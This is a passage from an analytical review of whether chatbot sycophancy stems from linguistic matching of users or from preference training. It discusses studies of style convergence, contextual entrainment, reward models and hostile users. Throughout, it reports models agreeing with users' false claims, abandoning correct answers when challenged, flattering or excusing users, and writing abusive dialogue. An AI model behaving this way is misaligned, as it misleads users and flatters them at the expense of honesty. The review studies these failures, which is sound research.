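| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 | −.005 |
| People seeking technical support | .022 | .104 | .012 |

ChatGPT appears to match its users two or three times as strongly as they match it. Some of that gap may come from the length of its replies. Long replies are more likely to contain a negation, which makes q high when users are scored. If 30% of users' messages and 70% of ChatGPT's replies contained a negation, and both sides matched with a = 0.3, ChatGPT would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and its users 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. These shares are invented, but they produce almost exactly the real scores even though both sides match equally strongly.

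The comparison with conversations between people is fairer, because people's messages are short and q is less likely to lower their scores. Their negation scores were still indistinguishable from zero, so ChatGPT, which scored 0.213, probably does match its users' negation more than people match each other's.

The noun score is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The English WildChat sample has the same number of conversations as the Ubuntu sample but more than ten times as much text, so ChatGPT had far more chances to repeat a user's noun. The nouns also include "code", "error", "function" and "character". When a user asks about an error in her code, any helpful reply is likely to use both words. Blevins kept only nouns with at least one synonym, so that each use involved a choice of word, but the user's topic still narrows that choice a great deal.

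The pattern held in all eight languages Blevins studied, including Russian, Turkish and Chinese. ChatGPT's function-word score ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian and was always roughly two to three times the users' score. It did not rise consistently during conversations. Of the 32 trends she tested, ten were statistically significant, some upward and others downward.

These logs come from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) covers 1,319 longer English conversations with the later GPT-4o. It compares the rates of ten kinds of function word in each message with the rates in the previous message and in a random message from a different conversation. The model's replies were more similar to its own user's messages than to the random ones by 0.068, and users' messages were more similar to their own chatbot's replies by 0.037.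 (The 0.068 equals Blevins's function-word score only by coincidence, since the scales differ.) The cap on Conv scores does not apply to this method, because it compares rates of use, so the asymmetry is more believable.

GPT-4o also matched the user most in its first reply, where the gap was 0.171. Over the next ten replies, the gap stayed at around 0.068. A person might adapt slowly while getting to know someone, but a model has the user's whole opening message available when it starts its first reply. Chen and colleagues note that custom instructions or memory, which are missing from the logs, could also have increased the matching in that reply. The random messages came from conversations on any topic, so some of the model's extra similarity may reflect a shared topic rather than matching. Much of that similarity was in articles and prepositions, which a discussion of code may use at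 a different rate from a love poem.

### Does the matching survive in newer models?

*Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results, but a model that adapts in its first reply and then stays level, as GPT-4o did, could easily fail its test. Wang and colleagues measured sentence complexity in several ways, such as how deeply phrases are nested, and looked for a difference between the two speakers that shrinks from the first eighth of a conversation to the last. The speakers' complexity tended to converge when both were people. When one was a language model, no single measure showed significant convergence, although a method that combined the measures did find a pattern.

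Evidence on more recent models comes mostly from writing tasks and suggests that they have strong default styles. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined models' revisions of people's essays. GPT-5-mini cut pronouns by 61% and increased nouns by 27%, which made personal arguments read like academic prose. Even when asked for minimal edits, models removed 31% to 56% of pronouns. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants gave a model bullet points for texts such as an apology letter. Drafts from one person's bullet points were no more alike in style than drafts from different people's. The essay results are stronger evidence, because a few bullet points may contain too little style to copy.

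Models also have trouble matching a style on request. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro imitated the target author in 29% of its reviews with a simple prompt and 36% with a more detailed one. Claude Opus succeeded in 2–3%, and GPT-5.2 in none. A model that repeats a user's nouns and negations can still be very poor at sounding like that user. For personal style as a whole, *a* may be close to zero in some current models, though a study of their ordinary conversations would be a better test.

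### Why words in the context come back

The most likely explanation for matching is still the one that Blevins and colleagues proposed, that models tend to continue a text as it began. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word). Words that appeared recently tend to get a higher probability, because people who mention a dog tend to mention it again. In Eberstadt's data, the previous turn boosted rare grammatical structures more than common ones, which is also typical of priming in people.

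Researchers have traced some copying to attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from earlier in the text to the current position. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they make B more likely when A appears again. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a cruder effect that needs no repeated pattern, called contextual entrainment. Any token that has appeared in the text becomes more probable, even an irrelevant one. For example, placing the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such words often became 10 to 100 times more probable, but their probabilities typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so a sensible answer usually remained more likely. When Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the 1,024 attention heads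 in one Llama model, the effect largely disappeared for questions about capital cities, while the model's other abilities barely changed.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended this to whole sentences in 26 models, and their results come closer to sycophancy. They put a false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. Such statements lowered a pretrained Llama model's accuracy from 79% to 22%, but the instruction-tuned version's only from 79% to 55%. In separate tests with true but irrelevant statements, including a statement in the prompt raised its probability about as much in the tuned Llama model as in the pretrained one. Tuning apparently didn't reduce this effect but helped the model answer correctly despite it.

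Entrainment could explain how matching a user's style leads to matching their stance, because a user's false claim is also part of the context. But the prompts did not present the false statement as anyone's belief. Entrainment makes a model more likely to repeat any words in the context, including those of people the user disagrees with. If a user writes, "My uncle insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and I keep telling him he's wrong," entrainment would pull the model toward Sydney, while a tendency to agree with the user would pull it toward Canberra. Testing claims that users quote only to reject them would help separate the two.

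Entrainment also affects a model's topic more than its position. When Liu and Chu's models read an opinion, opinions on both sides became more probable, though the side they read had some influence. Models that would have given a supportive answer to a survey question did so 82% of the time after reading a supportive opinion on a different question, and 73% of the time after reading an opposing one. This nine-point difference is far too small to explain why a chatbot would reliably take the user's side, although an opinion on the same question might have more effect.

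It is also unclear how far different kinds of copying rely on the same attention heads. Niu and colleagues found largely different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, such as capital cities and the colours of fruit. Liu and Chu found a shared set, 2–4% of all heads, but switching it off only halved the effect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that developers may have to look for each circuit separately if the circuits are narrow. If a model uses partly different heads to copy capitals and colours, there is little reason to assume that it uses the same ones to copy opinions and insults.

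### Matching words without agreeing

The studies of conversation measured style, and a model can match a user's style whether it agrees or disagrees. "Yes, Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "No, Sydney is not the capital of Australia" use the same names and mostly the same grammar. If a user writes that Canberra isn't the capital, a model that answers "That's not right" contradicts the user while matching the negation. ChatGPT's high negation score therefore doesn't measure how often it agrees with people.

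Eberstadt did compare meanings, using a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. In all eight pairs of models, the instruction-tuned model stayed closer to the meaning of the previous turn than its pretrained counterpart. This doesn't necessarily mean the instruction-tuned models agreed more, because such programs also tend to produce similar lists for two sentences that disagree about the same subject. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how chatbots might contribute to delusions, sensibly treats the matching of words and grammar separately from the development of shared meaning.

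These measures also don't distinguish a friendly tone from a hostile one, and everyday dialogues and technical support conversations contain little abuse for a model to match.

### If tuning lowers style matching, why would training raise sycophancy?

Instruction tuning tends to make models match users' style less, while preference training reportedly makes them more sycophantic. If one general tendency to match the user caused both behaviors, training should move them in the same direction. Chen and colleagues write as though it does, remarking that models trained on human feedback tend to validate what users say and mirror their style. The claim about style fits poorly with Blevins and colleagues' comparison of pretrained and tuned models.

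The conflict would disappear if instruction tuning weakened every kind of matching and preference training then strengthened it again. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) suggests that preference training could have this effect because people may prefer cooperative replies, and their feedback could then bias a model toward the user's own expressions. But the "instruction-tuned" Llama and Gemma models had also gone through preference training, and they still matched style less than the pretrained models. Any increase from preference training was therefore usually too small to undo the decrease from instruction tuning.

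A more natural reading is that training affects style and stance separately. Example answers teach a model a recognisable assistant style, which strengthens its default and leaves less room for the user's style. Raters may not care whether a reply matches their use of conjunctions, but they may well notice when it disagrees with them. Preference training could then lower a for wording and raise it for opinions. The approval hypothesis predicts this difference quite easily, whereas a general habit of continuing text does not.

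The strong version of the matching hypothesis could still be true, because it links tone to stance and implies nothing about style. But it is less appealing, because pretraining demonstrably produces a tendency to reuse words and structures, which later training partly suppresses. A supporter now has to explain why tone and stance should share a cause that doesn't also affect wording.

The evidence on training also comes from different models and different measures. A better experiment would measure how closely one model matches its users' style, tone and stance after each stage of training. Some developers of open models publish the intermediate versions, so outside researchers could do this without training a model themselves. If agreement rose during preference training while the matching of hostile tone fell, that would weigh heavily against the strong version of the hypothesis.

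## Which kinds of sycophancy are matching, and which are not?

If a student admits that her essay is weak and a chatbot tells her it is wonderful, the chatbot is being sycophantic by disagreeing with her. The matching hypothesis can't directly explain that reply, so it matters how much sycophancy involves matching the user.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers on sycophancy and sorts the behaviours along two dimensions. The first is whether the model is sycophantic toward the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or toward the user as a person (their abilities or emotions). The second is whether it does this explicitly, as with praise, or implicitly, as when it leaves out criticism. Explicit agreement with users' factual errors appears in 44 of the papers, but explicit praise of users' abilities or work appears in only 12. The research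 therefore concentrates on the behaviour that looks most like matching.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Dropping a correct answer after the user objects scored highest, at 2.13, and unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Mirroring the user's communication style scored −0.27, so these researchers mostly don't regard it as sycophancy, although Jain and colleagues treat the two as related. Mirroring the user's certainty regardless of the evidence scored 1.40. Individual researchers disagreed widely, and the ratings show how they use the word "sycophancy" rather than what causes the behaviour.

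A simple way to sort the behaviours is to ask what the user displayed and whether the reply moved toward it.

| Behaviour | What the user displays | Does the reply move toward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | The claim | Yes |
| Adopting the user's politics | An opinion, or just a party or identity | Yes, or toward a guess at the user's opinion |
| Praising the user's work | Pride, modesty or nothing | Only if the user thinks well of the work |
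| Validating the user's feelings | An emotion | It approves of the emotion but need not share it |
| Withholding criticism | Often a flattering account of events | Partly, since silence is not agreement |
| Dropping a correct answer when challenged | Doubt about the answer | Yes, though the user may not have offered another answer |

### Agreement, praise and giving way

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports several of these behaviours in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one test, the assistants were asked to analyse famous poems, but the prompt named the wrong poet. They could identify the real poets when asked directly, yet they frequently repeated the user's mistake without correcting it. This is a clear case of matching, but contextual entrainment, the tendency to repeat whatever is in the prompt, could also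 produce it without any tendency to agree with the user.

In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure". This fits the matching hypothesis better than the interpersonal circumplex, which predicts a firmer correction for hesitant users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a finding that surer statements, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

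Political sycophancy is often less direct, because a user might mention only a party and leave the model to infer the opinions that go with it. This can still count as convergence. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire found that people also shift toward how they believe their partner speaks. But the more the model has to guess, the more its behaviour resembles working out what the user would like to hear, rather than mirroring the user.

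Sharma and colleagues also challenged correct answers by writing, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. The model adopted the user's doubt, but entrainment can't explain the new answer, because the user had not mentioned India. It can't explain the apology either, because the user had not apologised, whereas a model that seeks approval has an obvious reason to apologise.

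The experiment on feedback is the most useful for telling the explanations apart. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, sometimes adding a remark about the text. Compared with their feedback when there was no remark, the assistants were more positive when users said they really liked the text and more negative when users said they really disliked it. A model that is warm to everyone would not become harsher, so these results fit matching. They also fit approval, because someone who dislikes a poem may enjoy hearing it criticised.

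The assistants were also more positive when users said they had written the text. Those users hadn't given an opinion of it, but people usually like their own writing, so the assistants may have been matching an implied opinion. A better test would have a user write, "I wrote this poem and I think it's terrible." An assistant that matches the user would agree, while one that flatters would reassure them. Sharma and colleagues varied authorship and liking separately, so their experiment didn't include this case.

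### Sycophancy as saving face

The main alternative to defining sycophancy as mirroring is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Later theorists divided face into positive face, wanting others to think well of us, and negative face, wanting them not to impose on us. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's face, either by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that would challenge them.

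This definition covers the student with the weak essay, whom matching leaves out. It also makes sycophancy and hostility opposites, because flattery protects a person's face and an insult attacks it. If models have a general tendency to protect face, the most sycophantic ones should be the least likely to insult anybody. But a tendency to match the user could still produce both behaviors, by making a model friendly to friendly users and hostile to hostile ones.

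Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared the models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with replies written by people.

| Behaviour in replies to requests for advice | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

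Another test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the posters to be in the wrong. Models protected the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters did. Some of that gap must reflect the commenters, since Reddit has a reputation for bluntness and people there write for an audience as well as for the poster.

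To avoid relying on human standards, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 quarrels in which the forum had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

This result could come from pure matching of stance, but a model that excuses everybody would produce it too, with *a* = 0 and a lenient default. Cheng and colleagues' work on remedies suggests that this is a serious possibility. When they rewrote the stories in the third person, so that neither party was the user, GPT-4o still excused both sides in 35% of cases, compared with 40% before. Llama-3-8B's rate fell only from 68% to 64%, and a larger Llama model's rate barely changed. Each version may have been slanted enough to make its original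 narrator look innocent even in the third person. Some models also kept addressing the person in a third-person story as "you", so the rewriting may not have fully removed the user. Even so, the two-sided test is weaker evidence of convergence than it first appears.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also describes AI sycophancy as preserving face, but one of its observations favors the matching hypothesis. Skilled human flatterers create opportunities for praise, whereas chatbots mostly affirm opinions or emotions that the user has already revealed. Du and colleagues offer this as theory and did not test it. An example from Cheng and colleagues counts against the hypothesis. A woman asked how to be more confident when making new friends, and DeepSeek began by saying that it wanted to validate what she was feeling, although she had asked a practical question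 and hadn't described any feelings.

The models that agree most readily with false claims may not be the ones that most protect the user's self-image. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, which measures how much models protect the user's self-image. The benchmarks differ in many ways, so this contrast doesn't prove that the behaviours have separate causes. But researchers have also found that agreement and praise can be separated inside models, which makes it less likely that a single tendency explains all sycophancy.

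### Does the user's mood change the answer?

A user's emotions allow a more direct test, because the model can respond to a mood by adopting it or by being careful around it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* compared models' independent verdicts with their replies to users, using 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld its verdict from 27.7% of the posters it had judged to be in the wrong, and Llama 3.3 withheld its verdict from 46.3%. Replies were rarely harsher than the independent verdicts.

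Part of this difference may come from the prompts. The prompts for the independent verdict asked the model to comment on or evaluate the post, whereas the user's version contained only the post. A model might leave out a judgment because it wasn't asked for one. This problem doesn't affect the second half of the experiment, which compared replies to the same user messages with and without information about the user's mood.

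The researchers told the models that the user had recently been feeling angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. On average, every mood made models more likely to withhold a negative judgment. Loneliness had the largest effect, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3, and joy had the smallest, at 7.8. Models can't simply have matched their judgments to the user's mood, because they were more lenient with both cheerful and miserable users.

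The replies to unpopular opinions are harder still to explain as matching. When the user was in a negative mood, models that would otherwise have disagreed, or agreed only in part, often took no position. For GPT-4o, anger raised the rate of switching from disagreement to a non-committal reply by 63.2 points. Negative moods also generally made models less likely to move from partial to full agreement. If these moods had increased *a* for stance, full agreement should have become more common. A model that goes from "you're right about some of this" to "it's a complex issue" has stopped discussing the user's opinion, as people often do with someone who is upset, rather than moved toward it.

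The tone of the replies also fits tact better than matching. Models expressed more empathy under all seven moods, especially for sad, distressed and angry users. A model matching an angry user would instead sound angrier. However, the models only learned about the anger from a short description, and it wasn't aimed at them.

The study also found that the emotions in the replies became less like those in the user's post. This apparent divergence is weaker evidence about matching than the increase in empathy, because the post was the same whatever mood the researchers described. If a model wrote a sadder reply to match a user described as sad, that reply could also have been less like an indignant post about politics.

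Models' answers also depend on how open users seem to disagreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages containing questionable claims. Models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unreceptive to disagreement, and with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The approval hypothesis explains this easily, since contradicting unreceptive users is more likely to annoy them. Matching can explain it too if those users also sounded surer of their claims.

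### Do raters reward agreement?

Some evidence supports the view that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, but it is weaker than the consensus among researchers suggests. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% agreed with this view.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and then estimated how each feature affected the probability that people preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed this probability by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

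Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake scores higher than every correction by the same amount, and their result becomes

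new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β is how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and the gap is 1. With β = 1, the odds rise to about 0.68 and the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. But a model that started out agreeing once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1% of the time with β = 2.

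Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, increasing the number of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on prompts where the corrections scored higher.

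This can happen even when raters don't like flattery. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater who shares the user's misconception will choose the answer that agrees with it because that answer looks correct. They suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, checked the preference data most carefully, separating justified from unjustified agreement. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. Across all claims, the gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie.

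For true factual claims, the gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. Much of what raters rewarded was therefore agreement with users who were right. For unjustified moral claims, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena's large gap fits the suspicion about people who rate replies to their own messages, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Cheng and colleagues found similarly small differences on social sycophancy. In one collection of advice queries, 38% of preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones.

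Language models can also act as raters, and the instructions they are given can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for appealing values such as empathy and supportiveness. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with 20 such schemes and with 20 that favoured the opposite values. Models trained with the first set agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the second. This three-point difference is small, given that the researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce this effect.

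### Why this favours approval, and how a defender of matching can reply

The approval hypothesis can explain all the behaviours on the list. Raters who enjoy agreement, praise and tact would reward all of them, including those where the user displayed nothing to copy. Matching explains agreement with false claims well and some praise, but it has trouble explaining reassurance and evasion. However, if raters' approval causes sycophancy, there is no obvious reason for sycophantic models to return users' hostility too, unless raters also like that.

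Defenders of matching can best reply that preference training needs an existing tendency to strengthen. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage that optimises answers against the reward model, and concluded that pretraining and instruction tuning probably contributed. The formula from Shapira and colleagues also implies that training cannot greatly amplify agreement in a model that almost never agrees with mistakes. Pretraining could therefore supply a general tendency to match, which preference training strengthens wherever raters like the result.

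This reply is plausible, but it concedes that approval decides which kinds of matching survive, so the *a*'s for tone and stance would no longer have to rise and fall together. The defender would also need evidence that the original tendency included answering hostility with hostility, and that later training left some of it in place.

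## What do models do when the other speaker is hostile?

If sycophancy comes from a general tendency to match the user, models should also answer hostility with hostility. The best-known evidence that they do is the Lancaster study of parking disputes, published in the *Journal of Pragmatics* in April 2026. Lancaster University claimed in its announcement that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The study is much better evidence of how a model writes a quarrel between other people than of how a chatbot treats a user who insults it.

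### Five quarrels over parking

Tantucci and Culpeper used five arguments that people had filmed and posted on YouTube as examples of rude or nasty behaviour. They gave ChatGPT 4.0 the context and the transcript up to a certain line, then asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. ChatGPT wrote an alternative to each line this way, but they always continued the transcript with what the people had really said, so its alternatives never changed the course of the quarrel.

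They scored every line with a formula:

impoliteness = 2 × impolite constructions + impolite words + 1 if it targets "you" + scaled length

An impolite construction is a conventional pattern, such as a threat or an insult, and scaled length is the number of standard deviations by which a line is longer or shorter than average. In one dispute, a man told a woman who was driving the wrong way round a car park that he would have her arrested if her car touched him. His line scores 4.9, with 2 points for the threat, 1 for "you" and 1.9 for its 20 words. His next line, "No", scores −1.3 because it is short. Length matters so much in this formula that a courteous line of 24 words would get 2.6 points for length alone, nearly as many as the 3 points "idiot" gets before any adjustment for length.

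| Estimate per line | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impoliteness score | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Impolite words | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Contains sarcasm or another implied insult | 27% | 9% |

People were more impolite than ChatGPT by 0.53 points, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.97 in the accepted manuscript's appendix. (The main text gives 0.04 to 0.73, which the appendix lists for a different quantity.) But the formula gives no points for sarcasm, which ChatGPT used about three times as often as people did. When one man threatened to smash another's glasses into his face, the real reply was a string of obscenities, while ChatGPT wrote "real tough guy, aren't you?" In earlier research, Culpeper found some evidence that people judge unconventional insults to be ruder than conventional ones. So ChatGPT was less openly rude, but the two may have been closer in how insulting they were.

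Tantucci and Culpeper suggest that ChatGPT used sarcasm to dampen the conflict. But the people in the car parks never heard its replies, so the study can't show that the sarcasm would have calmed them.

### Did ChatGPT match the lines it answered?

*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* concludes that ChatGPT normally matched the impoliteness of the previous line, as people did. The evidence is that people and ChatGPT differed by 0.10 in how balanced their exchanges were, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.65. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT reciprocated as people do, because the interval includes both no difference and differences larger than the 0.53-point gap in overall impoliteness.

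Even a precise estimate of zero might not show matching. The manuscript gives no formula for balance, but it appears to be the average difference between a line's score and the score of the line it answers. Suppose half of the lines in a quarrel score 0, the other half score 4, and a model answers all of them with lines that score 2. The average difference is zero, but the model's replies don't depend on how rude each line was, so *a* = 0.

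ChatGPT's lines also became more impolite as the disputes went on, by 0.08 points per turn, or 1.2 points over 15 turns. The main text gives an interval of 0.1 to 0.14, which can't be right because it excludes the estimate. The appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the true rise could be close to zero. Some of the later lines are strikingly abusive, such as "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to key someone's car. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* prints these two lines in a sequence that reads like a quarrel between two ChatGPT characters, but under the study's procedure each line answered something a real person had said.

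Tantucci and Culpeper interpret the rise as a conversation gradually overriding the model's safeguards. A simpler explanation is that the people in the transcripts were getting angrier, so a model with a constant *a* would get ruder too. If the impoliteness of the lines ChatGPT was answering rose by 0.16 points per turn, for example, its own rise of 0.08 would suggest that *a* was about 0.5. The published analysis relates ChatGPT's impoliteness only to the turn number, so it can't show whether *a* increased or stayed constant.

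### Nobody had insulted ChatGPT

A more basic problem is that ChatGPT was writing dialogue for a character. Its actual users were two linguists who were asking it for help, and its replies to them were civil. If it was converging on its users, it was converging on two polite academics. They asked it to explain each line, and it wrote that its sarcastic reply to the man who made the threat "shifts the tone from direct confrontation to social ridicule". Another explanation began "From an interactional pragmatics perspective", which is the linguists' own field. At some points, it also asked them to confirm that the abusive material was for an academic project.

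Supporters of the matching hypothesis could answer that the distinction makes no difference if a model continues text in its opening tone. That is a reasonable defence of a mechanism learned in pretraining. But it makes the other speaker much less important, because hostile text would then have the same effect whether a user wrote it in anger or pasted it in for analysis.

ChatGPT may also have been drawing on what it had learned about such quarrels. In one dispute, a woman joined in by saying "Excuse me" and asking a man to please move. ChatGPT instead had her say, "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." It might have picked up the tone of the men shouting at each other, or it might have learned that people in filmed parking disputes are usually rude. Testing it on a calm parking dispute would help separate these explanations.

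An OpenAI spokesperson said that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since updated its default systems and made the model more reliable in long conversations, as Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*. This limits what we can learn from the study about current products, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o wrote those lines. The *Guardian* also quoted two other linguists, Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre, about ChatGPT's capacity for abusive language. Their own research, mentioned in Uppsala University's *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?*, concerns whether ChatGPT can identify rudeness, which a model could do very well without ever returning an insult.

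### When the user insults the chatbot

About a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*. Most of the evidence suggests that chatbots respond calmly.

For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with moderators to recruit Reddit users whose toxic comments had recently been removed. The users talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4. There were 553 conversations, and about a fifth of those the researchers analysed included swearing, contempt or attempts to make the chatbot misbehave. The chatbots "never responded in anger or frustration". When one man justified his comment by calling its target stupid, the chatbot adopted neither his tone nor his opinion. It said it understood that he had reacted strongly, told him that name-calling was unproductive, and offered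 to suggest better ways to make his point.

The approval hypothesis doesn't fit that reply very well either. Taking the man's side would have been a more obvious way to please him, and other users complained that the chatbots were condescending. One asked whether the bot's actual purpose was to piss him off. But the researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people understand or reflect on their behaviour, so they were supposed to be patient and somewhat critical. The conversations also had a median of only three messages from each side, which left little time for a quarrel to build.

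Other studies find that models become less warm without becoming abusive. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* summarises a study by Quan and Chen (2025), which found that ChatGPT 4.0 was less engaged when prompts were impolite than when they were polite, but not clearly impolite itself. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) tested GPT-4 on 156 prompts, 52 of them negatively phrased. Only 14 of those 52 got a negative reply, and the paper describes a "rebound" in which the model offsets negativity with a softer tone. One weakness is that GPT-4 rated the tone of its own replies. Negatively phrased questions are also much milder than abuse.

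A calm reply to a hostile user is compatible with a fair amount of matching. Suppose a model's default tone is 0.6, as in the earlier example, and the user's is −0.8. With *a* = 0.3, the reply's tone is 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18, which most people would call neutral. Only a reply warmer than the default would show that the model was compensating for the user's hostility. GPT-4's replies even show slight signs of matching, because most of the few negative ones followed negative prompts. The evidence therefore counts against strong matching of hostile tone in assistants, but it can't rule out weak matching.

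Guey and colleagues ran abuse tests in which the user insults the model directly, and these are a better guide to how models respond to hostility than questions that are merely gloomy. They point out that a concise answer can move the task forward without inviting more conversation. A short, correct answer is less warm than the assistant's usual manner, so a study that looked only for insults would miss the change.

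Models can also fail in the opposite way, by apologising too much. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines "acting distressed" as either of two reactions to a hostile user. In one, the model collapses into self-criticism, apologises repeatedly or gives up. In the other, it becomes angry or sarcastic and insults the user back. The desired response is to stay calm while correcting the work or setting a boundary.

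Treating these reactions as one behaviour makes sense for a developer who wants neither, but it makes the hypotheses harder to test. The approval hypothesis predicts the apologies, and the matching hypothesis, at least on tone, predicts the insults, yet a model that always grovels and a model that always insults the user could get the same score. The grouping also suggests an explanation that none of the four hypotheses includes. Hostility may disturb whatever keeps a model in its usual role, so that the same model might grovel to one abusive user and insult the next.

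### Does rudeness make a model give up a correct answer?

The approval hypothesis predicts that an angry user will get more concessions than a polite one. Testing this requires a baseline, because models also change their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?"

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures that baseline on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of the questions right. When challenged, it abandons a correct answer with probability *k* and corrects a wrong one with probability *c*. The challenge then changes its accuracy by

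(1 − p) × c − p × k

Accuracy rises when *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). If *c* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. A model that started at 60% would gain 6 percentage points when challenged, while one that started at 90% would lose 6. Counting only abandoned correct answers would make both models look sycophantic, even though the challenge made the first one more accurate.

The effect of a challenge also depended on how long the reply could be. When three setups of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, had only 96 tokens to reply before giving a final answer, a challenge left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, it raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 points in all three. This complicates any test of rudeness, because if models write shorter replies to rude users, they may reconsider less carefully and become less accurate even without sycophancy.

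News reports conflict on whether rudeness helps or hurts a chatbot's performance. *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that the rudest prompts in a Penn State study seemed to get the most accurate answers. It also reports a newer finding, by the researcher behind that study, that tone can change computing costs by as much as 44.3%. *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (Caddy, 2026) covers research suggesting that rudeness makes chatbots less likely to fix a problem. These findings on rudeness concern how well a model performs a task and don't show whether an insult makes it abandon a correct answer.

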